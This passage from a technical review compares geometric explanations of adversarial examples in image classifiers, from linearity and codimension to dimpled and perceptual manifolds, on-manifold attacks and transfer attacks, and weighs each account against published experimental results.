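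For a linear classifier, the gradient-sign step is exactly the worst case, and it flips the label once ε exceeds the absolute value of the image's score divided by ‖w‖₁. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% at ε = 0.25. They argue that deep networks fail in the same way because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

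The best evidence for the linear account in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a comparison with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near a learned centre. At ε = 0.25, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of attacked MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a maxout network. The linear account also suggests that one attack often fools several models because they learn similar weights. When a maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an attacked image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

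In the formula, the ε needed to flip the label depends on the ratio of the weights' L1 norm to the score, so a larger image is not necessarily easier to attack. Suppose every pixel is copied into a 2×2 block and each copy gets a quarter of the original weight. The image has four times as many pixels, but the score and the L1 norm are unchanged, so the same ε flips the label. The linear account does not explain what determines this ratio.

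Exact linearity cannot be the full explanation either. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that it does not easily explain why attacks with many steps do more damage than a single step. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so recomputing it at each step would gain nothing.

### Weights that the data do not determine

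Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use codimension to explain where those weights come from. They argue that training finds a boundary that is correct on the manifold but wrong at many points near it, and that each extra dimension of codimension gives an attacker another direction to try.

Suppose the last n − d inputs to a linear classifier are zero in every real image. The weights on those inputs never affect the training loss or test accuracy, so training does not constrain them. But an attacker can change those inputs, and the ε needed to fool the classifier is the score divided by the L1 norm of their weights. If those weights are all zero, no attack off the manifold works, however high the codimension. This account therefore explains why training can leave a classifier vulnerable, but ε can't be calculated from it without knowing the size of those weights.

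Training on images off the manifold helps little unless they lie in the right directions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with a random ±ε added to each pixel, and its error rate under attack was 86.2%, only slightly below the 89.4% of ordinary training. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise has almost no component along any particular weight vector, so training with it hardly penalises a weight vector that makes the network vulnerable.

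Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculate the size of the unconstrained weights for a small network in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Each of the network's m hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Training changes only the first layer, and all the data lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace. Every update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training images, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value, as in the concentric-circles experiment.

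With the usual starting values, that leftover part is large. If k of the m hidden units are active at an image, the component of the score's gradient that points off the subspace has, with high probability, a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2m}\cdot\frac{n-d}{n}}$$

With half the units active and d much smaller than n, this is about 0.5. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a perturbation perpendicular to the subspace flips the label. Its length is at most C × score × (m/k) × √(n/(n − d)), where C is a constant and k is the number of active units that push toward the other class. The direction depends only on the leftover weights and the current label, so the same perturbation works on many images.

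This second theorem requires a codimension of at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²n), which limits the network to at most three hidden units for MNIST and about 200 for 224×224 colour photographs. The bound on the gradient does not have this restriction.

### The dimension-gap theorem

Haldar and colleagues also study two-layer ReLU networks, but they train both layers until the weights settle into a fixed direction. Each image starts as a d-dimensional signal from one of k clusters, and a distance-preserving map places it in n dimensions. They then add a separate random shift to each cluster, with standard deviation τ in each of the n coordinates, and a little noise to each image. The cluster centres must be nearly perpendicular and have length √d, and the signals must stay close to their centres.

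Under these conditions the trained network almost certainly classifies fresh samples correctly. The theorem shows that small perturbations z off the manifold nevertheless change its answer. With g = n − d for the dimension gap and c for the smaller class's share of the clusters, their sizes are

$$\lVert z \rVert_2 = O\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k g \tau^2}}\right), \qquad \lVert z \rVert_\infty = O\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\ln(2g)}}{c\, g\, \tau}\right)$$

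The first is the displacement, and the second is the largest change to any input value, which corresponds to ε. The assumptions keep the total length of a shift bounded as n grows, so τ has to shrink like 1/√n. If the total length stays fixed, the required displacement levels off, while the required ε falls toward zero roughly as √(ln g / g). Much of that fall comes from spreading the same displacement over more pixels. For perturbations along the manifold, the bound on ε does not fall to zero.

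Here the off-manifold part of the weights comes from training rather than from leftover starting values. After enough training, each hidden unit's weights are a weighted sum of the training images, so their off-manifold part is a weighted sum of the cluster shifts and the noise. Haldar and colleagues call this part "volatile" because it contains none of the signal and acts only as an extra constant during training. An attacker can still use it. The shifts do carry information about the label, however, because all members of a cluster have the same label. The network is therefore using a real regularity in its training data, although a person would consider it meaningless.

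The two groups disagree about what causes the vulnerability. Haldar and colleagues point out that if the data lie exactly in one flat subspace, as Melamed's group assumes, training to convergence makes the off-subspace weights negligible relative to the trained ones. They conclude that the vulnerability Melamed's group found comes from stopping training early and starting with large weights. Melamed and colleagues had shown that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, can make their network more robust. Both remedies helped only slightly in simulations by Haldar and colleagues, where the clusters are shifted off a common subspace.

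Each side is probably right about its own data. Convergence also matters less in practice than the argument implies, because the training signal weakens as a network grows confident. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops at a moderate score, and Haldar's group accepts that starting values still affect any finite run.

Real images are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Even with two clusters, one condition requires gτ² to exceed about 2,900, and another requires nτ² to be a small fraction of d. If the constant hidden in the order notation is 1, d must be above 57,000, whereas Haldar and colleagues' own estimates for MNIST run from 13 to 38. The predicted trend still appears outside those conditions. Haldar and colleagues put grey borders around MNIST digits, which adds pixels but no information and leaves the distances between images unchanged. As the border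 widened, the displacement needed to fool a convolutional network fell and then levelled off.

### A boundary that clings to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe the decision boundary rather than the classifier's weights. They propose that the boundary lies almost flat against the manifold, with shallow dimples that pass just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images, instead of cutting across the manifold between the two classes. An attack then only has to push a cat image a short way off the manifold to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it does not point toward real pictures of guacamole.

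In the model, training first pulls the boundary close to the manifold within a few epochs (passes through the training data), then slowly forms the dimples. Steep slopes off the manifold make the dimples easier to form, because the boundary needs to bend only slightly to put each image on the correct side. The steepness also means that a small ε is enough to fool the classifier, though the model includes no estimate of its size. Adversarial training deepens the dimples.

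The model also explains a puzzling result that Mądry's group published in 2019. They altered each training image so that a network would misclassify it, labelled the image with the wrong class, and trained a new network on these images alone. The new network still classified many ordinary photographs correctly. In the dimpled model, altered cats lie below the original boundary and carry the label "guacamole", so the new boundary has to pass above them, roughly where the old one was, with real cats still on the cat side.

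Shamir and colleagues could observe both phases directly when the data lay on a line or a plane. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, but they note that it was already small before training. Every account here predicts a nearby boundary, so the measurement does not show that the boundary follows the manifold.

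The test of the steep slopes is also inconclusive. The share of the perturbation's length that ran along the estimated manifold was 0.27 on MNIST, 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A random direction would give 0.14, 0.20 and 0.15, so only the CIFAR-10 perturbations pointed off the manifold more than chance would predict. The part along the manifold caused 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the scores. These percentages are close to the squares of the shares, as they would be for a linear function perturbed along its gradient.

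The paper leaves open why the same perturbation often fools different networks, suggesting only that they may all cling to the same manifold.

### How much of image space a class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues define a class's perceptual manifold as the region of inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that if the "cat" region extends through nearly all of image space, every photograph of a truck is close to it.

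To sample a region, they start from uniformly random pixels and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio, computed from the variances λ₁, …, λₙ along the principal axes of the samples:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}$$

If the variance is equal in q directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is q. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, which matches images to text, gave similarly high values for "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters.

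To connect spread with distance, they model the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

$$\frac{n-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The expected squared difference between two random pixel values is 1/6, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance.

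By comparison, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a squared displacement of about 3. The first term alone exceeds this if the ellipsoid lacks more than 18 dimensions. With d = 3,060, only 12 are missing, so the first term is within the limit. The second term is harder to keep small enough. In the paper's simulation, with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance was still about 50 when no dimensions were missing. This is a distance of about 7, four times what the attack can cover.

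The group then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracy (accuracy under a strong set of attacks at 8/255) from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had smaller participation ratios, down to about 250. The squared distance from random pixels to the region was near zero for the most spread-out regions and rose to about 600 for the least spread-out. A few samples from the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer, and these came from the regions with the lowest participation ratios.

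The correlation is clear, but it is weak evidence that spread causes vulnerability. The sampler starts from random pixels, which vary equally in all 3,072 directions, so a network that reaches 90% confidence after a tiny step will always show a ratio near 3,072. The ratio is then high because the region is nearby, which means the two measurements partly capture the same thing. The 90% threshold is also not equally suitable for all networks, because robust networks typically give only 60 to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, so it excludes most real photographs of the class. Finally, adversarial training could reduce both spread and vulnerability without one causing the other.

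The word "dimension" is misleading here too, because the participation ratio measures only how evenly the region spreads. Confidence varies continuously with the input, so any image inside the region has a small ball around it that is also inside. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. Putting 250 into the ellipsoid formula gives a distance of about 22, which wrongly implies that the most robust networks are practically immune at 8/255.

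### Errors that lie on the manifold

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found a counterexample to all the accounts that rely on directions off the manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, they trained networks to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions and with a codimension of just 1. After 50 million training points, one network made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that could move a point only along its own sphere then found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

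They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it gets a fraction p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error on it is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to any equator one draws on it, so even errors packed into a single cap are close to most points. With 1% errors and n = 500, the limit is 0.10. Doubling that distance means cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

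The distance of 0.18 is small compared with the 1.4 that typically separates two random points on the inner sphere, but less so compared with the 0.3 gap between the spheres. A point moving straight outward from the inner sphere crosses even the best possible boundary, halfway between the spheres, after a distance of 0.15.

The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so it doesn't rule out an error-free one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links any two points less than a set distance apart, just above √2. In high dimensions, this connects the points of the inner sphere and leaves those of the outer sphere isolated, so even a modest training set gives a classifier that almost never errs under attack. The spheres are therefore hard for standard networks but not for every method.

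The result also depends on the data having many dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. On a 15-dimensional sphere with an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error could be as large as roughly 0.6 of the radius. If digits really have about 15 intrinsic dimensions, this mechanism does little to explain why tiny perturbations fool digit classifiers.

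### What higher resolution does

Gilmer's limit is one of several results based on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional sets to lie close to almost everything. Some of these results state that adversarial examples are inevitable for any classifier, provided that each class is spread smoothly enough through image space. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked that condition and found that it fails. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its principal axes. For photographs of seeds, the average volume was about e^(−0.8n) at 32×32 pixels and e^(−2.9n) at 96×96. With classes this compact, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so it provides no guarantee. The volumes are rough because the group had to generate most of the images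 by altering real ones.

Networks still became easier to fool as image resolution increased. The researchers trained 192 networks on three image datasets at resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400, then measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, that figure fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures, which the networks had to classify by the generator that made them.

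A lower change per pixel does not mean a shorter displacement, because there are 39 times as many pixels. The table converts the study's results for one architecture, ResNet50. The attack did not limit the change to individual pixels, so the table gives the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the nearest counterpart of ε.

| Images and training | Change per pixel in grey levels, 64×64 | Same, 400×400 | Displacement, 64×64 | Same, 400×400 |
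|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, standard | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food, adversarial | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated, standard | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| AI-generated, adversarial | 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

If a network first shrank each 400×400 image to 64×64, fooling it would take the same change per pixel at both sizes, but 6.25 times the displacement at 400×400. For the food images, the actual displacement grew by less than half that factor. For the AI-generated images, it shrank, so those networks were more fragile at the larger size by both measures.

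Neither pattern is a clean test of the dimension-gap theorem, which assumes that extra pixels leave the distances between images unchanged. Adding grey borders satisfies that assumption, but enlarging an image increases the distances. Higher resolution also reveals fine detail, which a network can learn to rely on. This probably matters most for the AI-generated pictures, where faint traces may be the only clue to the generator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks.

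### Predictions that separate the accounts

Nearly all of these accounts predict that ordinary networks misclassify some inputs close to real images, so finding more such inputs doesn't support any one account in particular. The accounts differ in which factors they predict will change the ε needed to cause an error.

| Account | What determines the ε needed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
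| Linearity | Score divided by the L1 norm of the gradient | Many small steps succeeding at a far smaller ε than one step |
| Leftover starting weights | Size of the weights before training | Small starting weights giving no more robustness |
| Dimension gap | Cluster shifts and number of uninformative inputs | The same ε sufficing after the addition of blank pixels |
| Dimpled manifold | Depth of the dimples | A boundary equally close along the manifold and off it |
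| Perceptual manifold | Spread of each class's region | A highly robust network whose regions still fill nearly all directions |
| Concentric spheres | Error rate and dimension of the data | Equal fragility on low-dimensional data |

The grey-border experiment supports a role for codimension, because the digits themselves did not change, but it does not distinguish leftover weights from cluster shifts. Distinguishing them would require training networks on real images for a long time from very small starting weights, to see whether the vulnerability off the manifold disappears. Attacks confined to the manifold need several times the displacement, as the dimpled model predicts, but the same would be true of a linear classifier whose gradient points mostly off the manifold.

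The perceptual-manifold account needs to be tested with an intervention, because none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the spread of its regions. If someone reduced that spread directly, without showing the network any attacked images, and robustness rose, that would be much better evidence for the account than the correlation.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes whether an error exists within a given distance from whether a particular attack can reach it, two questions that these accounts often conflate. The codimension and sphere accounts address the first question. A gradient-sign attack also needs the gradient at the original image to predict well how the loss changes over the full step, and only the linear account gives a direct reason to expect that.

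## Perturbations that stay on the manifold or change the true label

An attack can succeed without leaving the data manifold. If a network misclassifies 7s with a certain slant, an attacker can tilt an upright 7 until the network misclassifies it too, and the result is still a digit someone might have written. Stutz and colleagues call such an image an on-manifold adversarial example. The difficulty is making sure the edit has not turned the original digit into a different one.

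### When the original label is still true

Let p be the true distribution of images and labels, and let x̃ be an edited version of an image with label y. By the definition of Stutz's group, x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example for a classifier f if

$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \ \text{ for every other label } y'$$

In words, the classifier no longer gives the original label, but that label is still the most probable one. The formula has no term for the manifold, but it excludes images off the manifold. Those images have probability zero, so the probability of a label given such an image is undefined. The formula also doesn't limit the size of the edit.

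Suppose someone gradually turns a 5 into a 6 by closing the gap at its lower left. Early on, perhaps 70% of images with that shape are 5s, so a classifier that answers 6 is making an on-manifold error. Later, 70% of such images are 6s, so 6 is the correct answer. A classifier that still answers 5 is then wrong, but the definition does not cover this error because the classifier's answer has not changed.

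The most probable label can differ from the one a person would choose. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a toy dataset in which one strong feature matches the label, say, 95% of the time and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. With 10,000 weak features, each could have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 0.03 to one side of zero, depending on the label. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 can move its mean to 0.03 on the other side. The strong feature still favours the original label by 19 to 1, but the weak features together now typically favour the other label by tens of millions to one.

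Tsipras and colleagues used this dataset to prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Stutz and colleagues object that the attack changes the true label, which it does under their definition. Anyone who regards the strong feature as the real content of the input would disagree. Nobody knows p for real images, so researchers have to rely on human judgement or a generative model.

### Changing the latent code

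One way to stay on the manifold is to edit an image's latent code, the short list of numbers from which a generative model draws it. An encoder turns the image into a code z, and the attack looks for a change ζ that raises the classifier's loss on the redrawn image:

$$\max_{\zeta}\ L\left(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\right) \quad \text{with every entry of } \zeta \text{ at most } \eta \text{ in size}$$

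This works like PGD, except that the budget η applies to the code instead of the pixels. Stutz and colleagues used η = 0.3. On their FONTS dataset, the code is the list of settings that generates each letter, so the redrawn image is exactly on the manifold. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and faces, they trained a separate generative model for each class. They did this to avoid changing the label, since a model trained only on 5s should draw only 5s.

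The safeguard is weaker than the definition because a model of one class can generate an image that is possible for that class but more typical of another. For example, FONTS allows letters to turn by up to 90 degrees, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs. A full check would compare the image's probability under every class's model.

The edits mostly look deliberate. On FONTS the attack visibly shifted and rotated the letters, and elsewhere it thickened strokes, removed the tail of an 8 or took the collar off a pullover. Some of the learned models produced misshapen letters, and most of the attacked faces were not very realistic, so those images were only approximately on the manifold. On-manifold examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones, and they usually changed the pixels more.

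### Projecting each step

In 2021, Shamir and colleagues kept the attack in pixel space but restricted its direction. They used an autoencoder to estimate the manifold's tangent space at each image. At every step of a PGD attack, they either projected the gradient onto the tangent space or removed the part that lay in it, then rescaled the step to a fixed length. The attack limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, not the change per pixel, and stopped as soon as the classifier's label changed.

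The off-manifold attack needed only 1% to 3% more displacement than the unrestricted one, while the on-manifold attack needed about four to six times as much. The last two columns of the table show how much the same restriction would increase the displacement needed against a linear classifier.

| Dataset | Unrestricted displacement | On-manifold displacement | Ratio | Ratio for a linear classifier, measured tangent share | Same, random gradient |
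|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.85 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

If a fraction a of a linear classifier's gradient lies in the flat space, an attack confined to that space has to move 1/a times as far as an unrestricted attack. Shamir's group measured the tangent fraction of ordinary perturbations as 0.27 on MNIST and 0.18 on the other two datasets. Using these values for a predicts the on-manifold displacements to within about 10%, so most of the large difference between the two attacks is due to the flat space having so few directions.

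The on-manifold perturbations were often easy to interpret. One added a loop to the top of a 7, which the network then classified as a 9, and another shortened the wings of a plane, which the network classified as a bird. On ImageNet the changes were mostly too small to see. But the experiment did not check whether the perturbations changed the true label, and a 7 with a complete loop is a 9. The average displacement of 3.68 on MNIST is not far below the 4.5 that Mądry's group considered enough to confuse a person.

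"On-manifold" is also a loose description of these images. A straight step of 3.68 leaves a curved manifold, and the autoencoder was not accurate enough to locate the manifold at this scale. Its reconstructions differed from the originals by an average distance of 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet. If the paper's mean squared errors are per pixel, they imply much smaller gaps, but the ImageNet gap would still be about 3.9, several times the perturbation. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was also trained only on planes and cars, so its manifold did not include birds.

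### Comparing the two kinds of attack fairly

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, concluded that on-manifold attacks are more successful, which seems to contradict these results. The table gives their networks' accuracy under PGD and under an attack on the latent code.

| Dataset and training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent code |
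|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

Against ordinary networks, the latent attack did better than PGD only on CIFAR-10. It did far better against all three adversarially trained networks, but the two attacks had different budgets. On MNIST, PGD could change each pixel by 0.3, while the latent attack could change the latent code by 1 and had no limit on pixel changes. Xiao's group chose the latent budgets by looking at the quality of the generated images. Adversarial training prepares a network only for small pixel changes, so larger ones can be expected to succeed. The comparison also lacks a control for accuracy on images that the generative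 model has rebuilt without any attack.

In their other experiment, they computed the principal directions of each CIFAR-10 class and confined one attack to the 500 directions in which the images vary most and another to the 500 in which they vary least. Both attacks had the same Euclidean budget. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% under the first attack and 22% under the second, compared with 5% when the attack could use all 3,072 directions.

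This result is compatible with the projected attacks. When attacks use the same number of directions, they do more damage along directions in which real images vary more, as Bordt's group found for gradients on generated digits. But on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues' off-manifold attack could use 2,944 directions, while their on-manifold attack could use 128. The 500 directions also far outnumber the roughly 30 dimensions that neighbour methods estimate for CIFAR-10, so many of them probably lead off the manifold too.

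Xiao and colleagues also argue from a mathematical model that ordinary attacks neglect on-manifold directions. In the model, each class is a Gaussian distribution, and the loss measures how improbable an input is under that distribution. If the distribution has zero variance in some direction, any step in that direction has infinite loss, so an attacker will always take it. This result follows from the choice of loss, whereas a real classifier's loss off the manifold depends on what it has learned.

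### The link to ordinary errors

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes that a network makes on new data. To test this, they trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked them all. On FONTS and EMNIST, networks with lower test error resisted the latent attack better. The relationship was less clear on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less faithful. The success of pixel attacks, however, hardly depended on test error unless the networks had trained on attacked images. Because only the amount of data varied, this difference is good evidence that the two kinds of example have different causes.

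On-manifold robustness still differs from low test error. Test error measures how often mistakes occur, whereas the latent attack measures how many images have a mistake within the attack's range. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. On Gilmer's 500-dimensional spheres, a network with no errors on 20 million test points still had on-manifold errors close to typical points. FONTS has only six continuous settings, so the two measures have much less room to diverge.

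If on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, training on them should improve accuracy on ordinary images. It did so on FONTS, especially when training images were scarce, but the benefit was smaller on datasets whose manifold was harder to model. In the 2022 experiments by Xiao and colleagues, this training raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 78.1% but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.8% to 78.9%. It also gave no protection against pixel attacks, under which the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 3.2%.

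### Whether a larger step leads to another class

A perturbation that starts by leaving the manifold could, in principle, come back to it among images of another class. Suppose a real image of another class lies at distance D, and the attack's step makes an angle θ with the line toward it. After a step of length r, the distance to that image is

$$\sqrt{D^2 + r^2 - 2Dr\cos\theta}$$

The distance to the other image shrinks until the step length r reaches D cos θ, where the distance is D sin θ, and then grows again. If D is 10 and the angle is 84 degrees, the best step is about 1 long and still ends 9.95 from the other image. A step can halve the distance only if the angle is 30 degrees or less. Apart from clipping, a larger ε only moves an FGSM example further along the same line. PGD can change direction between steps, but for an ordinary network its perturbations still look like noise, not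 like parts of another class.

The perturbation budget ε also limits which images an attack can reach. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for the most similar pair of images with different labels. They measured similarity by the largest difference in any single pixel value, so it can be compared directly with ε. Two of the datasets were SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into a few broad classes.

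| Dataset | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training images | Budget in the study | Closest training pair as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures depend on leaving out a few duplicate or very noisy images. These budgets and the usual ε = 0.3 on MNIST are all too small to turn one image into a known image of another class.

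Yang's group goes further and infers that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on data where different classes are always at least 2r apart. On such data, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is right under every perturbation up to r, because the attack moves an image at most r from its own class and leaves it at least r from any other. The value of r would be 0.37 on MNIST and 0.106 (27/255) on CIFAR-10.

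This guarantee covers the labels in the dataset and assumes that unseen images are equally well separated. A single sharp pixel can create a large separation by this measure. Shifting the one-pixel-wide bar by one pixel produces an image that differs from the original by 1, the maximum possible, although both are the digit 1. The closest MNIST images with different labels differ by less than that.

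### When people see a different digit

People can see a different digit at budgets well below 0.737. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) edited digits to change what people see while staying within a given ε. Their program searched for an image of another class that closely matched a test digit after a small rotation or shift, and edited the digit toward it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

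| Budget ε on MNIST | Label changed, automatic edits | Label changed, edits by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

So a budget of 0.3 can change the true label of about a quarter of digits, even though it is below the nearest-class guarantee of 0.37. Tramèr's group suggests that MNIST doesn't contain such in-between shapes because its digits are all centred and straightened. These label changes came from deliberate edits, whereas a gradient-sign step of the same size against an ordinary network usually leaves the digit legible under the noise.

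A network that keeps the same answer under every change up to ε will keep it even when the change alters the true label. Tramèr and colleagues call the resulting mistakes invariance-based adversarial examples. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had described a similar study with human labellers. In the 2020 experiments, an undefended network gave the new label for 33% of the successful edits at ε = 0.3, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Another network was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any perturbation up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 63% of the automatic edits within that limit and 12% of those made by hand.

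Budgets for photographs leave a wider margin before a perturbation changes the true label. Tramèr's group cites work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. For ImageNet, they cite a pattern of size 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training changes how large perturbations alter an image. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training. The results looked like noisy versions of the original image when the attack targeted an ordinary network, but often looked like images of another class when it targeted an adversarially trained one. In the latter case, blending gradually from the original to the attacked image gave a plausible transition. According to Tramèr's group, changes of 32/255 were enough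 for such transitions on CIFAR-10, whereas Tsipras's group normally trained its CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255.

The gradients of these networks also follow edges and other visible features of the object, an effect that researchers call perceptually aligned gradients. The effect is not limited to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the input. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that some researchers take the effect as a sign that robust networks learn features closer to those people use.

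Shamir and colleagues use the dimpled-manifold model to argue that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further away in directions off the manifold but leaves it about as close along the manifold, so a larger part of the gradient points along the manifold. Bordt's group measured a rise in tangent share from 0.31 to 0.68 after adversarial training, which fits this account.

An image can look like another class without lying on that class's manifold. Even at a tangent share of 0.68, slightly more than half of the gradient's squared length points off the manifold, and taking the sign raises that proportion to about 70%. Tsipras's group judged its images by eye and did not measure how far they were from real ones. The images show that a larger ε can make an input look more like another class if the network is robust. Some of them may no longer be adversarial examples, because the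 true label has changed as well as the network's prediction.

### Pulling perturbations toward the manifold

An attacker who cannot inspect a network can build adversarial examples on a substitute and hope that they transfer. Liu, Guo and Gao (September 2026) proposed in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* that transfer often fails because attacks drift off the manifold, where the decision boundaries of different networks have less in common. Their method applies an "anchoring" operation to the attacked image before it enters the substitute network. By default, this shrinks the image to 0.9 of its width and height and then enlarges it again. The method also searches for a better starting perturbation by testing candidates on three slightly altered copies of the substitute.

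They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 0.03, using ResNet-50 as the substitute, and tested the resulting images on 12 other networks. The method raised the average success rate from 22.5% to 39.3% across 16 combinations of existing attacks. The table shows the method's two parts separately for plain PGD.

| Version of PGD | Average success on the 12 networks |
|---|---|
| Plain | 15.2% |
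| With resizing only | 20.2% |
| With the better start only | 20.0% |
| With both | 28.6% |

The gain in transfer is large, but the evidence that the manifold is responsible is weak. Resizing a 224×224 colour photograph to 0.9 of its width and height still leaves about 120,000 independent directions, and nearly all of them lead off any manifold with a few dozen dimensions. Resizing removes the finest detail, and an attack that can't rely on fine detail may transfer better for that reason alone. The attack also returns the perturbed image, not the resized version, and each step still takes the sign of the gradient, which can put fine detail back.

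Comparisons between anchoring operations are inconclusive. Two image generators, which should pull an image closer to real photographs, raised the full method's success rate to about 33%. A third, more compact generator reached only 25.4%, below the 28.6% for resizing. Rounding pixels to fewer brightness levels also reached 28.6%, although it does not obviously make an image more like a real photograph.

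Liu and colleagues support their explanation with success rates and shifts in the networks' internal features, neither of which measures distance from real images. *Hard-label Manifolds* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a measure of closeness, FID, for attacks that see only the predicted label and search for a perturbation in a shrunken version of the image. By this measure, these attacks were up to twice as close to the data. But FID compares the average features of two sets of images, so it gives no distance for any single image. A more direct test would run the 2026 attack with and without anchoring on a dataset with a known manifold, such as FONTS, and measure how far the resulting images are from that manifold.

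## How the classifier's answer changes as the step grows

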